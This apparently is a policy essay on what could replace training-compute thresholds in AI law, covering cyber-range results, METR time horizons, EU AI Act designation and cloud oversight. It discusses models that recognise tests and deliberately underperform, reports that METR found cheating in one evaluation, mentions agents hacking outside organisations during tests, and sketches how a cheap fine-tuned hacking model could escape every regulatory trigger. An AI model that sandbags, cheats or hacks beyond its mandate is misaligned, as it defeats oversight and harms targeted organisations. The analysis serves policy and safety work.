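| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

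AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what someone who stole the weights or got round the safeguards might achieve. That is worth measuring, but it does not show that a member of the public could do the same with the public version. There was also nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

The jump from no successes to nothing but successes also exaggerates the difference between the models. A model must complete every step of an attack on a range, so a moderate gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing the attack. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, and has only one try at each, its chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. For a 32-step attack like The Last Ones, that chance is about 3% when q = 0.90 and about 72% when q = 0.99.

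Tests with many separate tasks give a more gradual picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for a model.

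### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do it. It isn't how long the model can work alone, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

METR gets the horizon from a curve that it fits to the model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If a task takes a person t minutes, the model's chance of success is

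p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t))).

The fit determines a and b for each model. A higher a means a better chance on a one-minute task, where log₂ t is zero, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon p is one half, so the exponential must equal 1 and its exponent must be zero:

a − b log₂ t = 0, so log₂ t = a/b, and t = 2^(a/b).

If a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, close to the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5. The same model would have a 24% chance of completing an eight-hour task. For an 80% chance, a − b log₂ t must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, about 1.39, which gives t ≈ 26 minutes. The 26-minute figure is more relevant to a company that needs dependable work, while the 128-minute horizon is more relevant to an attacker who can fail several times and keep trying, and even that may be too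 low.

The curve averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, while the longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Growth was slower from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, or less than fourfold annually, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

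The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous blogger (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times are all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. The blogger could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time might change as well.

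At METR's latest rate, a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress. A rule for models above a certain horizon could therefore start applying to them about four months early or late. That is a long time when open-weight models are only a few months behind, but compute thresholds have larger errors.

Tenfold increases in time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

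A larger doubt is whether the horizon applies outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and its latest update includes tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer to the required standard than models from a year ago.

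The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous. He extrapolates from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and if some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible, the gap would look larger than it is. Even a much smaller gap would matter to someone predicting how much research AI can automate.

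The gap between test results and real-world performance matters less for hacking, because an intruder either gets into a network or doesn't, much as in a test with a checkable answer. Defenders make a real network harder to break into than an undefended practice network, but the attacker doesn't have to meet an employer's unwritten expectations about good work.

### Composite indexes

A benchmark is useful only for as long as some models fail parts of it, so comparing models across several years takes more than one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the underlying model, which resembles METR's curve:

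s = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

Here, s is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Software looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each.

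The index doesn't require a FLOP count, which is how it could show that Kimi K2.5 outperformed GPT-4 with less training compute. But the index inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three measures, but warns that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where models are also easier to train because their answers can be checked automatically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index.

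Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same rise in temperature. If so, one point on an index may represent a larger gain in capability at some scores than at others.

If Lewis is right, statements about the speed of progress are less reliable than they seem. For example, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's index, the AECI, has become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That estimate assumes that a point gained this year is worth as much as a point gained earlier.

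A regulator who only wants to know which models are above a certain level needs the order of the models, not a scale with equal steps. But an average score over many subjects can hide a dangerous speciality, such as GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting software flaws, which a hacking test shows much more clearly.

### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

Evaluators can also test a model without its developer's cooperation if the weights are public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 this way, and it did the same with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a joint test with AISI. The joint test found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at exploiting Chrome's software, a more specific result than an estimate of training compute could provide.

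When a model's weights are public, testers can run it on their own hardware, so the developer never sees the test tasks. They can also remove its safeguards, as a criminal could, and repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. Testers who rent hardware have to choose the provider carefully. For open models, METR looks for a provider that runs the model correctly and, because METR's tasks are private, keeps no data.

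Outsiders can test an open-weight model only after its developer has published it. Defenders can use the results to learn what to prepare for, but by then it is too late to stop the release. If a foreign developer keeps its weights private, outsiders can test only the version it offers them, with its safeguards on, and the developer can see their questions.

Tests of existing models also do not predict the capabilities of future models well. AISI found that open-weight models had moved closer to the frontier in cyber ability, but cautioned that this did not show whether they would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

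### What a failed test proves

A model that completes a task can do it under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers used poor prompts, the wrong tools or too little computing time. Tests that don't draw out a model's full ability therefore make it look safer than it is.

A model can also fail a test by chance. If it fails all ten of its attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. That would cost about $50,000 for a single task at $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy.

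Better elicitation helps, but testers can't try every prompt and tool. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, rather than look for its absolute limit. Those resources might be a few hundred dollars and public tools for a lone criminal, or millions of dollars and a team of experts for a state. This makes the test finite and ties it to the threat model. A model can then pass for one kind of attacker and fail for another, so calling it "safe" without specifying the attacker is too vague.

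### Tests that become too easy

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, testers can't tell how capable it is. METR has had this problem measuring a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. It failed so few long tasks that the data could hardly determine its horizon. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

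In June, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that they could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). When tests cannot establish such a limit, evaluators depend more on the company they are evaluating. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

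Harder tests are slow and expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, before counting the work of designing the tasks. The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks models can complete roughly doubles in that time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range the first time AISI tested them.

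A saturated test, one that models pass too easily, can still show a regulator whether a model has reached a certain dangerous level, because it doesn't matter how far past that level the model is. Saturation is a bigger problem for forecasts and for claims that a model remains below a higher level that nobody has yet built a test for.

### Changes after the test

Evaluators usually test a model before release, with the tools and techniques available at the time. These can improve later, so an old result may understate what the same model can now do. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers forecast these improvements, monitor how people use the model, and work with other developers, outside testers and governments to find better ways of drawing out a model's capabilities. Governments hold classified data that companies can't use in tests, but those data are so specific that lessons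 from one such test may not apply to others.

Models that keep learning after release would make the problem worse. Today's models mostly keep the same parameters, because training them on new tasks tends to damage what they learned before. If developers overcome this, a model could gain abilities or lose its safety training through use, and the evaluated version would no longer be the one people were using.

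### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might follow rules more carefully than it otherwise would, which makes tests of behaviour misleading. It might instead deliberately perform below its ability, which undermines capability evaluations, since more prompts and computing time don't help if the model holds back.

Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

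This evidence is reassuring about GPT-5, but METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Reviewers can find only what the model writes down, and the questions work only if the company answers them truthfully. Testers can't fully apply either check to a foreign model whose developer doesn't cooperate, although if they have the weights they can at least read its reasoning. As models get better at recognising tests, a low score will become weaker evidence of safety, but a high score will still be good evidence of ability.

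### Compute as a condition of the test

Evaluations don't need training compute as a stand-in for capability, but their results depend on inference compute. A model usually scores higher if it can work for longer or make more attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A different limit might have changed both the horizon and its rate of growth.

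Repeated attempts matter as much as long ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 22 times has a 90% chance. In practice, a failed attack might alert the defenders, and ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Still, a model that looks weak by its average success rate can look dangerous when scored by its chance of succeeding at least once within a budget of a few thousand dollars.

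A useful score therefore comes with the number of attempts, the limits on tokens, time and money, the tools provided, and whether the safeguards were on. Testing at several budgets is better still, because a single figure cannot show whether the model has reached its limit or would keep improving. The same budget also buys more over time. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attack that a tester rules out as too expensive for a criminal may soon be affordable.

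Testers need their own chips, or access to someone else's, to run these evaluations, but far fewer than a developer needs for training. A government without a large AI industry could therefore test the models its citizens use, although it would need skilled evaluators and tests hard enough to measure the newest models' capabilities.

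## What could replace the compute threshold in law?

No single measure can do everything a compute threshold does. A capability score is closest to what regulators want to know, but someone has to test the model to get one. Company size and user numbers are easier to determine, but they miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A regulator can also designate models case by case, but only those it knows about. Most of these options already exist in EU or American law, usually alongside a compute threshold.

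### Choosing which models to test

A regulator can't fully evaluate every new model. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had 36 people in its evaluation unit in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By the autumn its AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If half of those 40 people only tested models, and each model took four people a month, they could test 60 a year. The regulator therefore needs a trigger, a fact that brings a model or company under a rule.

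Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and a small team can test 60. If the team chose models at random, it would find fewer than one of the 10 on average. If a trigger flags eight of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones, the team has about 58 to test and can find all eight. If the trigger flags 10% of the harmless models instead, the team has 107 to choose from and will probably find only four or five of the eight. In both cases, nobody examines the two dangerous models that the trigger missed.

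It also matters who holds the data, how easily a developer can game the trigger, and whether anyone can apply it before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend compute on these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* and conclude that the alternatives do worse. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote two earlier defences of compute thresholds, also co-wrote this one. They recommend using compute to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would give a small team a manageable list, but the threshold would have to keep rising, so it would miss even more capable models trained with less compute.

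The study is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Others propose capability scores, safety tests and user numbers. None of the six represents the Commission's position.

### A capability score

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe how a regulator could turn benchmark results into a legal test. Testers run a model on several benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA-diamond for science, MATH-level-5 for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. They combine the results into one score:

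S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ.

Here b₁ to bₙ are the benchmark results and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of results that capture most of the differences between models. A model is in scope if its score reaches that of a reference model. The authors use GPT-4o as an example but leave the choice to the regulator.

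The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. Kimi K2.5, which falls below the European compute threshold, would almost certainly outscore GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but so would many harmless models. Under the proposal, the regulator would update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. If it moves the reference up with the frontier, the list stays short, but a model that was on the list last year can drop off it while remaining just as dangerous. The AI Act's wording favours a moving reference, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

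A general score can also miss a model with a specialized ability. In the research behind the proposal, three combinations of benchmark results captured 97% of the variation between models. But they mainly reflected general knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the figure doesn't show that a general score would reveal unusual hacking ability. To save work, the proposal would also rule out any model that does badly on individual benchmarks. A model built for hacking might then be ruled out because it is poor at science, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation might only need its model to fail one benchmark.

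A developer can easily make its model fail a capability test by training it to get certain questions wrong. Companies that sell AI have a reason not to, because they advertise high scores and a regulator can compare those with the scores they report. This deterrent doesn't apply to developers without customers. Developers usually have the results first, but outsiders can repeat the tests on any model they can use.

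Another JRC study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding benchmarks for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These would identify specialist models better, but according to the study they are still in development.

### The size of the company

Revenue is easier to check than capability, because companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities. A developer could try to split itself into smaller companies, but California's law counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. Spending on AI research is harder to check, since a company has some freedom in how it classifies its costs. But a spending test would cover a start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing. Much of a frontier developer's spending goes on chips and cloud services, so a spending test would still partly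 measure compute.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the large companies that build frontier AI instead of individual models. They suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger for regulation. A developer's methods change quickly, so a rule tied to one property of a model can soon be out of date. Much of the risk also depends on what the company does across all its models, such as how it protects the weights and how it uses models internally before release.

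Goemans and colleagues see rules for companies as a useful foundation, because a company's structure, incentives and culture affect how it handles risk. Such rules could require a new review whenever a developer lets a model reason for longer or finds scaffolding that unlocks unexpected abilities, since a single test before release would miss both changes. Stricter versions would require companies to register or get permission to operate.

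The paper also gives three objections. Rules for companies do little about open-weight models or about development spread across many groups, where no single company is responsible. Licences may protect established companies from new competitors. And companies may treat compliance as box-ticking.

The worry about competition applies mainly to licences, since a rule that starts at a high level of spending burdens the largest companies and does not affect newcomers. Box-ticking can happen whenever a law requires a procedure, but outside tests can reveal whether the procedure works. The objection about open weights is the most serious, because someone who makes a downloaded model more dangerous may not be a large company, or a company at all.

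In California, New York and Illinois, the heavier duties apply only to companies that meet a revenue test as well as the compute test. A company that earns $10 billion but never trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is outside all three laws.

### The number of users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and proposes that providers above a certain size report monthly user numbers. A provider can count the people who use its own app, but it knows less about those who use the model through another company's software. One API account may serve a single programmer or a million people, and a provider could make its reach look smaller by selling through other companies. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model run on people's own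 machines.

User numbers also measure a different kind of danger. The study is mainly about bias. A popular chatbot with a political slant could slightly shift the views of millions of people, even if the model is far behind the frontier. The authors write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". If a regulator is looking for dangerous capabilities, a user threshold would pick out popular chatbots that lack them and miss a hacking model with ten users. It would also apply only after a model is released.

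The Digital Services Act already sorts online services by number of users, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers it the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. But the act doesn't regulate how developers build or train models, so she thinks the AI Act is still necessary.

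### Designation under the EU AI Act

The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption. Under *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model far below 10²⁵ FLOP can meet either condition.

The developer of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks, whatever the model's training compute, according to the European Commission's page for *Article 52*. A developer can easily check whether its model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but Article 51 names no benchmark or minimum score for high-impact capabilities, so the developer may not know whether its model has them. The JRC's capability score could fill this gap.

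When the Commission designates a model itself, it has to consider seven criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as estimated cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
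- results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and tools
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Parameters and data largely determine compute, so a small model looks unimportant on all three criteria. But the annex sets no weights for its criteria, so the Commission could rely mainly on test results. The annex also presumes high market impact once a developer has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Because the wording is "made available", a model in a large cloud provider's catalogue might qualify even if few of those businesses use it.

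The word "equivalent" could be a bigger obstacle. A model that matches last year's most advanced models may be dangerous, but its developer could argue that it isn't equivalent to today's.

The European Commission says it can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts. To issue an alert, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. An alert also needs a simple majority of members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 of the 60. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. Six months after a designation, the model's developer can ask for a reassessment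 if it has new reasons.

Case-by-case designation gives developers no fixed threshold to stay just below. The easiest way to avoid it is secrecy, because the regulator has to hear about a model before designating it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. Designation also depends on judgment, so the Commission may designate a harmless model because of public alarm or leave out a dangerous one after lobbying.

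The EU's 2026 amendments don't appear to have changed this system. The Commission's consolidated text labels amended passages, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such labels. Article 51 still lets the Commission amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that don't require a new act of Parliament. It is less clear whether the Commission could abolish the compute presumption this way, because Article 51 doesn't mention doing so.

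### One small firm under each trigger

Imagine a firm with 12 employees, $2 million in yearly revenue and 40 business customers. It downloads an open-weight model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token. It then trains the model on one billion tokens of a stronger model's answers about exploiting software. The training takes

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about one forty-thousandth of the European threshold. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, this costs less than $200. The stronger model's answers would cost more, about $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. Suppose that the finished model can break into company networks as well as the best models of a year ago.

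| Trigger | Level that counts | The firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁰, or about 4.2 × 10²⁴ if the base model took as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 | Missed |
| General capability score | GPT-4o's score | Probably higher | Included, with many harmless models |
| General capability score | Score of the current best model | Lower | Missed |
| Hacking test | Set by the regulator | High | Included if someone runs the test |
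| Revenue | $500 million a year | $2 million | Missed |
| Business users | 10,000 | 40 | Missed |
| Designation | Judgment on seven criteria | Strong mainly on test results | Possible if someone reports the model |

Only a capability test or designation can identify this firm's model. If the firm publishes the weights, researchers can test the model without permission, but criminals can download it at the same time. If the firm sells access privately, the regulator may depend on a whistleblower, a worried customer or the company whose model the firm copied to find out about it.

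The best replacement for a compute threshold is therefore several triggers joined by "or". High spending would bring in large developers before they train anything. A cheap screening test with hacking and biology tasks would cover everyone else's models, and a regulator could designate models that both triggers miss. The American state laws join compute and revenue with "and" for their heavier duties, which leaves more developers out. Using "or" brings in more harmless models, so the duties that follow should be light until a full evaluation finds dangerous capabilities.

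### The EU's power to compel a test

Identifying a dangerous model is of limited use if the developer can refuse to let anyone test it. According to the European Commission's page for *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider obeys the Act, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, but only in models already classified as having systemic risk.

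This creates a circular problem for the small firm's model, because the Commission may need to test the model to classify it. To get around this, the Commission could argue that it needs the test to find out whether the firm broke its duty to notify. Alternatively, the scientific panel could issue an alert, after which the Commission may use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter".

Once the European Commission has grounds for an evaluation, it can demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Testers may get every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests, so that the developer can't learn the questions. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover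 or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and €15 million would bankrupt the small firm.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked for documents. According to Mätzler, whose company represents AI providers, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

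The first serious dispute concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests this summer. Both companies supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could begin this month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

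The dispute may show how far the Commission's powers extend before a model's release. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened in these tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If those lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to compel tests of a developer's most advanced models while the developer uses them only for research.

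### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have given outsiders access by agreement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

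METR's first months of work there give mixed evidence about its independence. It criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI progress at the company had accelerated. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check much of its reasoning.

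In November, OpenAI made agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers that a bank cannot take away, these evaluators have only the access that OpenAI agreed to give them, so they may hesitate to publish something that would lose them future access.

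Such agreements could also make it harder for the same evaluators to work for the EU. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, its July regulation requires it to consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management, staff or resources. None of these automatically disqualifies the expert. A strict approach might exclude METR and Apollo Research, which have unusual experience with frontier models, while a lenient one could let an evaluator judge a company it depends on for access.

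### Compulsory testing in American proposals

In the United States, several proposals would give outside testing a legal basis. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing an advanced model. Its definition of an advanced model depends on training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

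Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined another approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. His criticism resembles the objection that licences protect established companies. Amodei runs one, but the duties would also fall on Anthropic.

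A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was less demanding in some respects. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence. If developers could choose their own evaluators, they would have a reason to pick lenient ones. To block a model, the government would have to prove to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be difficult without a thorough test.

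Amodei's plan covers frontier developers, and the senators' bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so neither would give an American regulator the power to test the small firm's model.

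## What can cloud providers see and refuse?

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many each customer uses and for how long, and it can close a customer's account. Who runs the customer's AI model determines whether the provider can also see what the model does. Providers can monitor and refuse customers even if training compute doesn't predict how dangerous a model is, because a model that took little compute to train still has to run on someone's chips. The United States now uses cloud providers for enforcement, but mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying.

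### Four roles for compute providers

Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and turn some people away. Banks have similar duties against money laundering. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using compute providers in the same way. They include companies such as Meta that mainly supply computing to themselves, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by owning its data centres. They give providers four roles:

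- Securing systems: protecting model weights, training data and the data centre itself against theft and attack.
- Keeping records: storing basic information on who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer.
- Verifying claims: checking a customer's identity, or whether a developer reported a training run that the law required it to report.
- Enforcing rules: refusing chips to an unlicensed developer, declining to host a model that breaks the rules, or shutting down a system that is causing harm.

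The proposal was meant to add to AI developers' duties, not replace them. Its main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, and many of its details concern training runs above a compute threshold.

Without a reliable compute threshold, two of cloud providers' four roles, security and record-keeping, still matter as much as before. Thieves can misuse a stolen model however little compute went into it. Verifying the size of a training run becomes less useful, and enforcement needs a new basis. A provider cannot tell from a customer's bill that the customer's model is good at hacking, so a regulator or an evaluator would have to supply that information.

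### Bare chips and hosted models

In the simplest arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a provider rents out chips and the customer installs its own software. The provider has billing records and basic technical data about its hardware. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks while they exchange updates. Inference for the public tends to rise and fall with demand and needs less traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably learn to tell the two apart and measure the compute each uses. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot confirm what data a model was trained on or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities.

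A provider can also run a model itself and sell access to it. Prompts and answers then pass through the provider's software, so it can scan them and refuse individual requests.

| | The provider rents out bare chips | The provider runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Known, but may be a reseller | Known, but may be a reseller |
| Amount of computing | Known | Known |
| Training or inference | Probably detectable for large jobs | Known |
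| Which model | Usually unknown | Known |
| Prompts and answers | Hidden without access to customer data | Readable, unless a contract or encryption prevents it |
| What the provider can refuse | The account or the whole job | The account or a single request |

The imaginary firm with 12 employees trains an open-weight model to exploit software. The training run takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single A100 chip could do in about nine days at full speed, so it would not stand out to any provider. When the firm later runs the model for its 40 customers on rented chips, the provider sees a small inference job like many others. The provider could compare the firm's files with those of known dangerous models, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so an exact comparison would fail. The firm could also encrypt the files.

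### Customer checks

Goemans and colleagues recommend cloud governance as one response to capabilities that users add to a model after training. If an attacker makes a weaker model more dangerous by giving it more computing time, the extra computing happens during the misuse, when a provider can still interrupt it. To detect the misuse, a provider can check its customers, inspect content or look for suspicious patterns of use.

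A know-your-customer check, or KYC, establishes who a customer is and sometimes who owns it. It works equally well for large and small models, and encryption doesn't prevent it. The privacy objection is that providers would have to collect identity documents from many harmless customers, and thieves could steal them. Checks also cost money and slow down sign-ups, which matters most for small accounts that bring in little revenue.

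Limiting checks to the biggest customers, as Heim and colleagues suggest for domestic users, would largely answer both objections. But it would also bring back a compute threshold, and the firm with one chip would fall below it.

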